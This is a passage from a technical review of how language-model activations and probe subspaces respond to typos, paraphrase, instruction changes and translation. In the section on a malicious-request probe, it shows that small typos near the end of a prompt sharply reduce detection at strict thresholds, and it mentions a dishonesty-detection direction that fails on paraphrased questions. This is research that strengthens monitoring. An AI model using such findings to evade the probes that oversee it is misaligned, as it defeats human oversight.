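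The size of the gap the theorem requires depends on the kind of change. In *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition*, Tran and Vu (2025) note that the classical version needs a gap about 157 times the size of the change to keep the error to 1%. They prove a better bound for changes that are largely unrelated to the leading directions. Its main term compares the size of the change with the variance $\lambda_k$ instead of the gap, so a cluster of large, nearly equal variances is much less of a problem. The gap only needs to be large relative to the part of the change that acts among the leading directions, which is small for random noise. For example, a random symmetric matrix with 4,096 rows and independent entries of variance 1 has a norm of about 128, but its effect between any two fixed directions grows only like the logarithm of the number of rows, which is about 8 here.

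Sampling error probably resembles this kind of noise more than distribution shift does. A shift that adds capital letters, a new language or a new prompt template changes the variance in particular directions, and those may well be the leading ones, so the more pessimistic classical bound is the relevant one. Even with random noise, under some assumptions, the top PC of the noisy matrix is completely random once the norm of the noise exceeds the largest true variance.

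Tang and colleagues show that when the true signal lies in the top k directions, the extra prediction error from using an estimated subspace grows with the square of the sine of the largest principal angle between the estimated and true subspaces. Their bound on that sine is proportional to $\lambda_1/(\lambda_k - \lambda_{k+1})$ and shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Halving the gap $\lambda_k - \lambda_{k+1}$ therefore quadruples the bound on the extra error, and compensating takes four times as much data. Massive activations weaken the guarantee further because they inflate $\lambda_1$ without widening the gap.

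A wide gap in variance makes a subspace easy to recover from new data, but doesn't make it useful. The massive activations in Llama's middle layers create an enormous gap between the first PC and the second, so a new sample of the same kind of text should give almost exactly the same first PC, even though that direction mostly reflects the first token of each text.

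## How far do a language model's activations move when its input text is perturbed?

A single typo moves the activation at the misspelled token a long way but has little effect on activations ten tokens later. Models differ in whether the disturbance shrinks or grows from one layer to the next. These measurements describe the whole activation, so they are the baseline for judging any claim that a subspace is more stable.

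### The effect of one typo

In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) took 100 prompts of 100 to 300 words and replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. They compared the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B before and after the change, using only typos that left the number of tokens unchanged. At the misspelled token, the activation rotated by 43° to 56° on average, depending on the model and layer. Its length barely changed, and the angle showed no consistent trend with depth.

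In Llama, the effect fell below 15% of its original size over about the next ten tokens at all four layers tested. The other two models showed the same decay at the deepest layer tested, but the decay was less smooth in Qwen's middle layers.

A typo can't change the activations at earlier tokens, because the model processes text from left to right. The typo affects later tokens only through attention. The model may also correct for part of the typo's effect. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) identifies neurons and attention heads that help recover the intended word, using nearby words in the early and late layers and wider context in the middle ones.

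Many probes read only the last token of the user's message, so David and colleagues also measured the rotation there, in Llama's final layer:

| Change to the prompt | Distance from the end (tokens) | Rotation at the end | Share of the angle between unrelated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing space | 10 | 3.4° | 10% |
| Neighbouring-key typo | 10 | 4.7° | 14% |
| Question mark becomes full stop | 1 | 7.9° | 23% |
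| Question mark becomes slash | 1 | 26.4° | 76% |
| Entirely different prompt | – | 34.6° | 100% |

These angles convert easily into distances. If the activation keeps its length R while rotating by an angle θ, it moves along a circle of radius R, and the straight-line distance between its old and new positions is the chord

$$\lVert x' - x \rVert = 2R\sin(\theta/2)$$

Dividing by R gives the relative displacement in the full space. It is 0.08 for the neighbouring-key typo and 0.46 for the slash.

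Activations from unrelated prompts are only 0.59 apart on this scale, whereas perpendicular activations would be 1.41 apart. Every prompt ends with the same end-of-message token, and the cosine of 34.6° is 0.82, which suggests that a shared component makes up roughly 82% of the squared length of that token's activations. The 14% in the table is therefore a better guide than the 0.08 to how far a perturbation moves the activations.

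The 43° to 56° angles at the typo are between activations at two different tokens, while the 34.6° angle between prompts is between activations at the same marker in two contexts. The larger angles at the typo therefore don't show that a typo matters more than a change of subject. A fairer baseline for the typo would be the angle between different tokens in the middle of unrelated prompts, which is presumably larger than 34.6°.

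In a short prompt, a typo can be close enough to the end to have a large effect on the final activation. When David and colleagues changed "France" to "Crance" in a question about the country's capital, the final activation rotated by 44.2°, but Llama still answered Paris. Adding a second typo made the disturbance 1.6 to 2 times as large.

### Why a probe can fail while its AUROC barely moves

To test whether such movements matter, David and colleagues trained a linear probe to distinguish benign requests from malicious ones. The probe's input was Llama's final-layer activation at the last token of the message, and its data came from 168,440 prompts in 29 public datasets. The researchers then added typos to the test prompts, such as a wrong key, a stray capital or a missing full stop. The typos were mostly near the end of the prompt and changed 3.3 characters on average.

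| Measure | Clean prompts | Prompts with slips |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.998 | 0.9925 |
| Malicious prompts detected, at 5% false positives | 99.5% | 96.7% |
| Malicious prompts detected, at 1% false positives | 97.4% | 85.4% |

AUROC hardly changed, even though the probe missed more than five times as many malicious prompts at the strictest setting. AUROC is the detection rate averaged over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%, and rates below 1% make up only a hundredth of that range. If detection fell by 12 percentage points at every rate below 1% and stayed the same everywhere else, AUROC would fall by 0.0012.

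The slips also affected prompts unevenly. On the probe's scale from 0 to 1, the median malicious prompt's score stayed the same, but one in twenty malicious prompts lost at least 0.49 and one in twenty benign prompts gained at least 0.185. At a 1% false-positive rate, the threshold depends on the highest-scoring benign prompts, so a few benign prompts with increased scores can raise it while some malicious prompts fall below it. The 85.4% figure already uses a threshold reset on the perturbed prompts, so recalibration can't recover the loss.

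Averaging over tokens can recover most of it, provided the typos are clustered. David and colleagues compared several probes on the slips near the end and on a much harsher test with a typo in every second word. The table shows the change in detections at 1% false positives, in percentage points:

| Probe | Slips near the end | Typo in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token only | −12.0 | −6.9 |
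| Linear, average of last 16 tokens | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| Small neural network, plain average over all tokens | −0.3 | −16.8 |
| Small neural network, weighted average over all tokens | −0.5 | −3.8 |

Typos that are close together have less effect on the average because most of its tokens are unaffected. When typos are spread throughout the message, few unaffected tokens remain. A learned weighting helps because it can give more weight to the more informative tokens, whereas a plain average counts the damaged ones equally.

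Making the probe more complex didn't help by itself. A small neural network that read only the last token lost 12.5 points, about the same as the linear probe. When David and colleagues added about 30 tokens of fixed, neutral text after the message and retrained the linear probe to read the end of that text, the loss shrank to 0.6 points, as expected from the rapid decay after a typo.

### Does the disturbance grow or shrink with depth?

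In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of changes: random characters, keyboard typos, random tokens, random words, synonyms and shuffled tokens. They applied these to 300 Wikipedia passages at rates of up to 50% and fed the altered text to four sizes of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models.

In GPT-2, the CKA similarity between clean and perturbed activations generally fell as the perturbation rate rose. It was lowest for random characters and typos, and stayed comparatively high for shuffling. Similarity was computed at each layer after removing the five coordinates with the most variance.

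This ranking is hard to interpret. A typo often splits a word into more tokens, which shifts every later token to a new position. CKA then compares the activations of different words, and the score drops even if the activation for each word has hardly changed. Only the random-token and shuffling perturbations are certain to keep the token count the same. The perturbation rates aren't equivalent either, since changing 5% of characters alters about 23% of five-letter words.

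Chan and colleagues also estimated *intrinsic dimension*, the number of dimensions in which activations vary locally. For each of N activations, they divided the distance to its second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest, giving a ratio $\mu_i$, and computed

$$\hat m = \frac{N}{\sum_i \ln \mu_i}$$

In a space with many dimensions, a point's two nearest neighbours tend to be almost equally far away, so the ratio of their distances is close to 1 and the estimated intrinsic dimension is high. In GPT-2, high rates of random characters and typos lowered the estimate in early layers, while random tokens produced the largest increase. Neither result shows whether the activations stayed in the same subspace, because intrinsic dimension doesn't measure how many directions the activations span. For example, a curve has an intrinsic dimension of 1 even if it winds through hundreds of directions.

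Random tokens, random words and shuffling changed intrinsic dimension more in GPT-2 models than in Qwen models. But random tokens and random words increased prediction error more in Qwen models, relative to each family's error on clean text. The families use different tokenizers, which makes their errors hard to compare exactly, but these results don't suggest that a larger change in geometry means a larger loss of performance.

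Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, tracked how perturbations such as typos, scanning errors, changes in capitalization and sound-alike word swaps affected activations through the layers of five larger models. They averaged the activations over all tokens in the clean text and in the perturbed text, and defined divergence as 1 minus the cosine between the two averages.

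In Phi-3.5 and Gemma-2-9B, the divergence was large at first, and 21% to 60% of it had disappeared by the final layer. In Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, it started small and grew, with little or no recovery except for sound-alike words. The divergence grew more in larger models. The ratio of late to early divergence was 1.6 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, 2.9 in Qwen2.5-7B and 4.1 in Qwen2.5-14B. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) reports a similar pattern in BERT, where the distance caused by replacing one token with a close alternative grew at every layer but the last.

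The growth in Llama doesn't necessarily conflict with the flat trend that David and colleagues found, because they measured only the misspelled token, while Labiosa and colleagues averaged over the whole text. Averaging could also hide some of the divergence in the middle layers. If one token has a massive activation that barely changes, that activation can dominate the average and keep the average's direction nearly constant, even when the other tokens' activations change a lot.

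Three further kinds of typo moved Llama's final-layer activations more than Phi's but reduced Llama's accuracy less. The divergence was 0.066 to 0.105 in Llama, equivalent to a rotation of about 21° to 26°, and 0.016 to 0.023 in Phi, equivalent to about 10° to 12°. Llama still solved 87–90% of the maths problems it had solved without typos, while Phi solved 60–72% of its own.

### Stable regions and error-correcting basins

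One explanation for how a model can tolerate so much movement is that its later layers ignore or correct small errors. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, looked for this by blending the activations of two prompts. They took the last-token activations A and B after the first layer, replaced A with

$$A + \alpha(B - A)$$

and ran the remaining layers as α went from 0 to 1. For prompts with quite different continuations, the output barely changed at first, jumped about halfway, and then barely changed again. In untrained models, by contrast, it changed almost steadily. The jump became sharper with more training and in larger models.

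These results suggest that activation space contains *stable regions*, within which later layers treat different activations almost identically. *Activation Plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) found that each successive layer of GPT-2 Large made the flat parts flatter and the jump sharper. Holding the feed-forward outputs constant eliminated this effect, but holding the attention outputs constant made little difference.

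Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, mapped these regions in more detail in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models. Starting from an activation x, they chose a perpendicular direction u and followed a circle of constant length:

$$\gamma(\theta) = \lVert x \rVert\left(\cos\theta\,\frac{x}{\lVert x \rVert} + \sin\theta\, u\right)$$

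They passed each point on the circle through one or more layers and measured how fast the output moved as θ changed. The layers compress differences between nearby activations where the output moves slowly and stretch them where it moves fast. Real activations lay in *basins* where the output moved slowly, and it moved fastest about 90° away on either side. On a circle through two real activations, a barrier of fast movement usually separated them, so the layers brought points together within each basin but pushed the two basins apart.

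Unlike pairs of real activations, pairs of synthetic ones usually shared one basin, even when Finlayson and colleagues gave them the same mean and covariance as real ones. Barrier height distinguished real pairs from these synthetic pairs with an AUROC between 0.94 and 0.98. PCA can't distinguish the two kinds of activation, because equal covariances imply equal principal components.

The synthetic activations also tended to shrink at layers where real ones grow, but their growth approached the normal rate as they passed through more layers. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as movement towards the regions that real activations occupy. The basins also appear to affect what the model writes. To make Llama switch from English to Chinese, the researchers set the size of the push separately for each activation, generally aiming for the bottom of the deepest basin within reach in the Chinese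 direction. On new text, 6.6% of next tokens were then in a script other than Chinese, compared with 8.2% for the best push of a fixed size.

It is less clear that basins correct typos. Finlayson and colleagues altered activations directly, and in many experiments removed the surrounding text. The activation for a misspelled word comes from real text and may have its own basin. If the activations for "France" and "Crance" fall in different basins, the later layers will push them apart. The growing divergence in Llama, Mistral and Qwen2.5 is consistent with this, and shows that recovery isn't automatic.

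### Are some directions corrected more than others?

These experiments measure how far whole activations move, or how the whole output responds, but not how much of the movement falls inside a chosen subspace. The intent probe comes closest because it reads a single direction. Its errors show that typos can move activations along a direction fitted to clean text. The experiment didn't measure movement along random directions, so its results don't show whether the probe's direction is more or less stable than the rest.

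There is some evidence that later layers treat directions differently. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, studied ordinary text without typos and found that, in five of seven model families, many layers partly reverse what the previous layer added. To see which parts they reverse, the paper approximates a layer's response to a small change as a matrix and finds the matrix's eigenvectors. A change Δ along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ leaves the layer as approximately

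$$\Delta + \lambda\Delta = (1 + \lambda)\Delta$$

At λ = −1 the layer cancels the change, and at λ = 0.5 it increases the change by 50%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the strongest components of the previous layer's contribution clustered around these two values, so a typo's effect could vanish along one direction and grow along another.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested whether meaningful directions are special in this respect. They built such directions from pairs of sentences that differ in one concept, for example "he" and "she". They then rotated an early activation towards one direction, or a mixture of two, until a late layer's activation had moved by a set amount. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the sizes of the push along two perpendicular directions, each divided by the push needed along that direction alone, the results fit

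$$|a_1|^p + |a_2|^p = 1$$

When p = 2, a push along a mixture of two directions takes effect at the same overall size as a push along either one alone. When p is larger, the mixture needs a bigger push. In Gemma-2-9B, p averaged 2.42 for the meaningful directions and 2.03 for both random directions and top principal components. At p = 2.42, an equal mixture needs a push only about 6% larger than either direction alone. The value of p was also above 2 for the meaningful directions in five other models.

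The model resisted mixtures slightly more than pushes along a single meaningful direction, which gives little reason to think that error correction protects the directions a probe would use. If a typo moves an activation along such a direction, the later layers may be less likely to suppress it.

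## Can the effect of rewording be confined to a few directions?

Rewording a prompt moves its activation along many directions, but a few of them can cause most of the drop in a particular classifier's performance. To make the classifier more robust, one could keep only the directions unaffected by rewording, or find the directions that rewording affects and remove them from the classifier. The evidence for removal is stronger, and it comes from a classifier that can still use nearly all of the activation space.

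Neither would be necessary if prompts with the same meaning converged inside the model, but they don't seem to. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, put questions into 12 templates with the same meaning and compared the resulting activations. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between two versions of a prompt grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. In an image classifier, by contrast, pictures of the same category moved closer together through most of the layers.

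The contrast may be less sharp than it looks, because Liu and Chu scaled the image activations to length one but not the language model's. Activations get longer with depth, so the raw distance between two prompts' activations can grow even if the angle between them stays the same. Still, the choice of template generally affected the language model's next-token scores more than the choice of question did.

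### Keeping the directions that paraphrases leave alone

Dasgupta and colleagues looked for directions with a high ratio of meaning-related to paraphrase-related variation. They tested their method on 1,400 groups of sentences. Each group has a central prompt, such as a question about the official language of France, and 20 paraphrases of it. Another ten variants change a detail (the currency instead of the language), and ten more change the topic (the longest river in South America). They used half of each kind for fitting and the other half for testing.

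They fitted a separate subspace for every group, at every layer of nine models with 4 to 16 billion parameters. Each fit used the activation at the last token and produced 32 directions, which they call the invariant subspace. To find out whether it carries the meaning of the prompt, they replaced the original prompt's projection with that of a donor prompt:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{original}} + VV^\top (h_{\text{donor}} - h_{\text{original}})$$

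They ran the remaining layers on the result and measured the KL divergence between the old and new next-token predictions, which is zero if nothing changes. They also did the reverse, replacing the orthogonal complement and leaving the subspace alone. The ranges are across the nine models:

| Part replaced | Donor is a paraphrase | Donor has another meaning, same group | Donor is from another group |
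|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant subspace | 0.034–0.052 | 0.337–0.427 | 0.974–0.986 |
| Orthogonal complement | 0.118–0.149 | 0.109–0.138 | 0.014–0.105 |

A model predicts much the same next token after a paraphrase as after the original, so we would expect paraphrase donors to have the smallest effect even if the experiment replaced the entire activation. The result is interesting because a change of meaning has 8 to 10 times the effect of a paraphrase inside the invariant subspace, but in all nine models it has slightly less effect than a paraphrase in the complement. The method has therefore found directions that respond selectively to meaning, at least near one prompt.

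It is less clear whether paraphrases in general leave activations unchanged along these directions. Each fit uses only ten paraphrases in a space of about 4,096 dimensions, so a direction may look invariant only because none of the ten happened to move activations along it. Suppose rewording moves activations equally along 500 directions. Ten paraphrases can reveal at most ten of these, so on average 98% of the next paraphrase's movement (in squared length) would be along directions that had looked invariant.

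The test on ten fresh paraphrases partly addresses this worry, since the effect of swapping the subspace stayed small. But the fresh paraphrases came from the same process as the ones used for fitting, so the test can't show how the subspace would respond to a style of rewording that the process never produces.

There are also only ten variants with a changed meaning, so their difference vectors span at most ten dimensions. At most ten of the 32 fitted directions can therefore have a ratio above zero, and the criterion doesn't determine the rest. This is consistent with the swap experiment, where subspaces of 1, 10 and 32 dimensions gave nearly the same results.

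It also suggests a simpler description of the method. With little regularisation, the informative directions are approximately the ten changed-meaning differences, minus their components along the ten paraphrase differences. The most useful control would be to repeat the swap without that subtraction. If the results stayed the same, the paraphrases would be contributing nothing. Dasgupta and colleagues swapped only their own subspace and its complement, so they did not run this control or test random directions or principal components.

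They did compare their subspace with principal components (PCs) in another way, by measuring how much of the squared distance between two groups' average activations fell outside each subspace. In five models, at most 1.4% fell outside their subspace, while 26% to 73% fell outside the subspace spanned by an equal number of PCs. These figures exclude the embedding layer, where both were zero.

This gap is hard to reconcile with their description of the fit. The 21 fitting prompts in a group differ along at most 20 directions. Thirty-two PCs would cover all of those, including the ten informative directions of the invariant subspace. PCA should therefore have captured at least as much of the distance as the invariant subspace, apart from what the 22 undetermined directions pick up by chance. Something other than the criterion must have differed between the two fits, so the gap isn't good evidence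 for the criterion. Their remaining comparison tested recognition of which model an activation came from, which is useful but different from stability under paraphrase. The invariant subspace scored 95% and PCA 86%.

Another problem with discarding the complement is that the model uses it, even when the meaning stays the same. Swapping in a paraphrase's complement changed the output about three times as much as swapping in its invariant part. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, reached a similar conclusion by dividing the space differently. On prompts with one-word answers, a region of fewer than 20 effective dimensions held most of the structure relevant to the next token. The thousands of directions outside it varied little from prompt to prompt, but disturbing them still disrupted what the model wrote.

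The effect of swapping the complement also depends on depth. At layers 3, 5 and 8, the swap produced a divergence below 0.01 in every model, averaged over all 1,400 groups. A likely reason is that later attention steps can still use the original prompt's other tokens to restore the information the swap removed. A swap near the output leaves fewer layers to do this.

Each subspace is specific to one group, so using the method on a new prompt requires writing variants of that prompt and fitting again. A monitor needs one subspace that works for many prompts, and the evidence is mixed on whether paraphrasing changes the activations within such a subspace. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) uses correctness labels to fit one to Qwen2-7B's activations for correct and incorrect answers to 817 questions. Template rewrites gave each answer five phrasings, and phrasing accounted for only 5.4% of the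 variance in the subspace. A probe trained on the original answers had an AUROC of 0.926 on rephrased answers to new questions.

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports the opposite result. A direction meant to detect dishonesty in deliberately mistrained models had an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on the original questions, but between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrases of held-out questions, in all five architectures. Swapping a few words for synonyms lowered the score about as much as restructuring the sentence. Although this experiment reworded the questions and the earlier one reworded the answers, it shows that a direction can separate its own data almost perfectly and still depend heavily on how the questions are phrased.

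### Removing the directions that rewording moves

In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for the directions that make a classifier fail when the instructions change. In their main experiment, a model answers a question from a maths or general-knowledge dataset. A second prompt then shows the model the question and its answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and tells it to reply Yes or No.

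They took the final-layer activation just before each reply, averaged these activations separately for right and wrong answers, and used the difference between the two averages as a probe, which they call the *readout*. Its average AUROC across 14 combinations of model and dataset was 0.815.

Many changes to the instruction did not harm the readout. When the prompt asked for a letter or a full sentence instead of Yes or No, the readout's AUROC was on average within 0.009 of the AUROC of a readout fitted to that format. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) similarly reports that probes trained under differently worded instructions were closely aligned with each other, but not with probes trained without any instruction.

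The readout's AUROC falls to 0.650 when the instruction reverses what a reply means, as when the prompt asks whether the answer is *incorrect*. This rewording doesn't change whether the answer is right, which is still what the readout has to detect.

A simple model with two coordinates shows how this can happen. Let the first represent the model's judgment of the answer and the second the word it is about to produce, with positive values for Yes. Under the ordinary question, right answers have the activation (a, b) and wrong ones (−a, −b). The difference between the averages points along (a, b), so the readout gives each right answer the score

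$$a \cdot a + b \cdot b = a^2 + b^2$$

Under the negated question, the reply for a right answer is No, so its activation becomes (a, −b) and its score drops to $a^2 - b^2$. If a and b are equal, every answer scores zero and the readout performs at chance. If b is larger, the readout ranks wrong answers above right ones. Deleting the second coordinate from the readout gives right answers a score of $a^2$ under both questions.

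Across the 14 combinations, the readout's AUROC tended to fall more where the model followed the negated instruction more reliably. On trivia questions, Qwen2.5-14B handled the negation correctly (its own replies had an AUROC of 0.853), but the readout's AUROC fell to 0.174, far below chance. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-7B tended to reply as if the question weren't negated (its replies had an AUROC of 0.351), and the readout's AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.779 to 0.733.

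Jang and colleagues found the directions to remove without using any labels for right and wrong answers:

1. They gave the model the same question and answer under five reply formats: Yes/No, True/False, A for correct, B for correct, and a full sentence. For each of the ten pairs of formats, they subtracted one activation from the other. They also took differences between ordinary and negated questions on two other tasks, judging whether one statement follows from another (entailment) and whether a response is safe.
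2. They subtracted the mean from each set of differences and computed the principal components of what was left.
3. They repeated the fit on two separate halves of the data and kept as many components as the halves agreed on, requiring every principal angle to be at most about 18°. The median number was eight.
4. With these directions as the columns of a matrix $E$, they replaced the readout $w$ by $w - EE^\top w$, and left its remaining weights as they were.

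Subtracting the mean in the second step is important because it removes any shift shared by all activations. Such a shift doesn't affect AUROC, so AUROC falls because of movement that depends on the answer. In the two-coordinate model, negation moves right answers down the second axis and wrong answers up it. If there are equally many of each, these movements average to zero, so subtracting the mean leaves them intact.

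Removing the *expression subspace*, as Jang and colleagues call these directions, recovered nearly all of the lost performance:

| Instruction | Readout | Readout after removal | Readout fitted to this instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, ordinary question | 0.815 | 0.818 | 0.815 |
| Correctness, negated question | 0.650 | 0.802 | 0.805 |
| Correctness, "No" means correct | 0.640 | 0.781 | 0.805 |
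| Entailment, negated question | 0.504 | 0.827 | 0.827 |
| Safety, negated question | 0.480 | 0.891 | 0.881 |

Removing the directions did not worsen the readout on the ordinary question, so whatever they contributed there must have been available elsewhere in the activation. The method also worked in Qwen2.5-32B, which Jang and colleagues tested after settling on the procedure. Negating the question reduced the readout's score to 0.42, and removing the directions brought it to within 0.007 of the score for a readout fitted to the negated question.

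The subspace was fitted using negated examples, but never the negated question it was tested on. The negated examples were about entailment and safety when the test was on correctness, and about correctness when the test was on either of the other two tasks. This shows that different tasks share the directions that negation affects, but not that the method can handle a kind of change missing from the fitting data.

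When Jang and colleagues found the directions using only the five reply formats, removing those directions raised the negated correctness result to just 0.733. Using only the negated pairs, which gave about three directions, raised it to 0.801. Changes in wording mattered less, since a subspace and readout taken from one family of instructions still reached 0.792 on negated questions in an unrelated family, compared with 0.652 for the readout alone.

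Jang and colleagues tested whether removing any eight directions would have had the same effect. They tried several alternatives on the negated correctness question, where the median AUROC had risen from 0.694 to 0.805 after the original removal.

Removing a random subspace of equal size changed nothing, but this is a weak control. Eight random directions out of 4,096 contain only about 0.2% of the readout's squared length, so removing them can hardly affect its scores. The expression subspace contained about half of the squared length. The leading PCs of the activations are a stronger control because they contained almost 99%. Removing them lowered AUROC by a median of 0.087, presumably because they held the signal as well as the interference.

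In the most informative controls, Jang and colleagues erased the identity of the instruction with two standard concept-erasure methods, LEACE and INLP, and the readout stayed at 0.695 and 0.689, respectively. LEACE targets differences between the average activations under each instruction, and INLP repeatedly removes directions that a linear classifier uses to tell the instructions apart. Neither method targets movement that depends on whether the answer is right. Finding the directions that reveal the instruction therefore doesn't identify the ones that disrupt the readout.

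The entire gain comes from which directions Jang and colleagues removed, not from having few dimensions. After removal, the readout can still use about 4,088 of the 4,096 dimensions. The researchers also didn't retrain it, so the gain can't come from having fewer weights to overfit.

Simpler methods achieve much of the same improvement. One is to fit the readout to labelled examples of two kinds, some where A means correct and others where B does. This readout scored 0.794 on the negated question. Another is to read an earlier layer. Halfway through the network, a readout with nothing removed scored 0.786 on the ordinary question and 0.783 on the negated one, and the large gap between them appeared only in later layers. Removal did slightly better than both methods and, unlike the first, needed no labels beyond those for the original Yes/No readout.

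The amount of data is one reason to trust this subspace more than the invariant ones. In the main analysis, Jang and colleagues had about 320 training questions for each model and dataset. With ten pairs of formats, that gives about 3,200 differences for each wording, before counting the negated pairs. They also compared two halves of the data and found nearly the same directions in each. Dasgupta and colleagues had ten paraphrases per subspace and didn't report a similar comparison.

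But removing directions has the same flaw as keeping them: both methods treat a direction as safe if none of the sampled rewordings moved activations along it. A new kind of rewording can move activations along such a direction and cause errors if the classifier uses it. Keeping only a small subspace leaves fewer of these directions, but may discard part of the signal. Removing a few directions leaves almost all of them, and loses signal only if the removed directions contain information that the rest of the activation lacks.

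### How much of the movement do a few directions hold?

Repairing one classifier requires finding only the movement that affects it. Confining the whole effect of rewording to a few directions is much harder, as work on translation shows. Translation is an extreme form of rewording because it can replace every token while leaving the problem the same. Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) studied it in *Beyond Accuracy*, using maths problems in 11 languages and four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each pair of versions of a problem, they measured what share of the movement's squared length fell inside a language subspace.

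They estimated this subspace in two ways. They first used MEAN-SVD to look for a constant offset between languages. It averages the activations for each language and finds the directions, at most ten, that separate the 11 averages. They also looked for shifts that recur across problems, using DIFFPCA, which subtracts each problem's average activation across translations from the activation for each version, scales the differences to length one, and computes their principal components.

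The share was lowest in the middle layers. On a second set of problems that played no part in the fit, ten directions then held the following:

| How the ten directions were chosen | Share of translation movement |
|---|---|
| DIFFPCA | 30–46% |
| MEAN-SVD | 24–45% |
| Ordinary PCA, no language labels | 27% and 35% in two of the models |
| Random | about 0.3% |

Ten directions therefore capture roughly a hundred times as much of the effect of rewording as chance would predict, but still less than half of it. Adding more directions increases this share slowly. In one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, DIFFPCA captured 48% with ten directions and 74% with a hundred, on problems from the same dataset it was fitted on.

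Ordinary PCA beat MEAN-SVD in the two models for which the table reports both. Much of the movement is along the directions in which activations already vary most, so comparing a language subspace only with random directions would have made it look much more specific to language than it is.

Punglia and colleagues then removed the subspaces and tried to identify the language from what was left. When they removed ten MEAN-SVD directions, the accuracy of a probe trained before the removal fell from 100% to between 24% and 36% in three models and to 95% in the fourth. Removing ordinary PCs lowered accuracy by a similar amount in the same three models, and removing random directions didn't lower it. But a probe retrained after the removal was at least 99.7% accurate in every test, even with a hundred directions removed, because traces of the language are spread across much of the activation.

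The translation result is consistent with the success of the expression subspace. Jang and colleagues kept their readout fixed, so they only had to stop it from responding to a few directions and didn't need to make the instruction undetectable. The translation result matters more to someone who plans to train a new probe after the removal, because that probe can learn to use the remaining traces.

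Deleting part of the language subspace while the model solves problems can raise accuracy but also make the model respond in the wrong language more often. In Qwen2.5-7B, the most accurate version of this deletion raised accuracy from 62.8% to 65.8%, but the share of responses in the problem's language fell from 99.8% to 80.6%. The share that were both correct and in the problem's language fell from 62.6% to 53.8%. Deleting only a single direction raised that share from 62.6% to 64.2%. Punglia and colleagues picked this version as the best of 37 using the same problems they scored it on, so the small gain may not appear on new problems.

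Slight changes to an image alter the input far less than rewording does. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (Jung, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studied slight changes that make a vision-language model change its answer, such as a smudge on the lens or a shift in exposure. For 255 images where a smudge changed Qwen3-VL-8B's answer, the study computed the difference between the activations at the end of the prompt with and without the smudge. Eight directions held 49% to 54% of the total squared length of these differences, depending on the layer, compared with 4.7% for random vectors of the same number and size.

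These percentages aren't directly comparable with the ones for translation, because Jung and colleagues measured the concentration on the same 255 differences they used to find the directions. This inflates the percentage for any subspace, which is why even random vectors reach 4.7%, whereas eight fixed directions out of 4,096 would hold 0.2%. Random vectors are also a lenient baseline, as random directions were for translation. Differences between unrelated images would be a better one.

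Jung and colleagues also compared input changes that altered the answer with those that didn't. In Gemma-3-12B, both kinds moved the activation about the same distance (15.2 and 15.6 on average), but in different directions. They used this difference to correct answers, by shrinking the activation's component in an eight-dimensional subspace whenever the model's next-word prediction was uncertain. They scored each subspace from 0 to 100 on how well this restored altered answers and left the others unchanged. On robot scenes with shifted exposure, a subspace fitted to answer-changing differences scored 73.4, and one fitted to harmless differences scored 61.5. On medical images, the gap was smaller, with scores of 70.0 and 67.9.

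Both subspaces have eight dimensions, so the difference must come from which directions they contain. The comparison didn't include random directions, so it doesn't show how much any eight directions would achieve. The subspace is also poor at predicting which answers will change. Using the activation's coordinates in it to identify the words where the two responses diverged gave an AUROC of only 0.55.

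The answers can also be restored without a subspace. On the smudged images, the subspace method recovered 66.3% of Qwen's altered answers and preserved about 94% of the others. A technique that instead contrasts the model's predictions with those for a distorted copy of the image also recovered 66.3% and preserved 92% to 93%.

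## Do inputs from a new distribution stay in the same subspace?

In vision networks, activations for inputs from a new distribution often stay in the same subspace, but they can move to a different part of it. Principal components (PCs) estimated on the new activations can have the same directions as the old ones despite this shift. The small part of the change that falls outside the subspace can also be the clearest sign that the inputs are new.

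Principal angles can't detect a change in the average activation. PCA subtracts the mean of each dataset before it looks for directions, so if every activation moves by the same vector, the PCs stay exactly as they were, however long that vector is. All the angles are zero even if the whole movement lies in the orthogonal complement. We therefore have to compare the averages separately. If μ and μ′ are the old and new averages, the share of the mean shift that lies inside the subspace is

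$$\frac{\lVert V^\top(\mu' - \mu)\rVert^2}{\lVert \mu' - \mu\rVert^2}$$

### Same directions, new positions

*Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zelezetsky, Cherepanov et al., 2026) measured both the angles and this share in agents that learn to act from images by trial and error. The main test was a simple platform game. One network turns each frame into a 256-dimensional activation, and a second, the policy, uses it to choose an action. During training, the agent's position and the layout varied, but the background and the agent's appearance never did. The researchers then froze the first network, held the game state fixed, and varied only the background, the decoy characters or the agent's appearance.

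The top 100 PCs of the training activations and of the test activations spanned almost the same subspace:

| Principal angle, from smallest | Training and test | Two random 100-dimensional subspaces |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | about 0° | about 13° |
| 11th | 1° | about 23° |
| 31st | 6° | about 39° |

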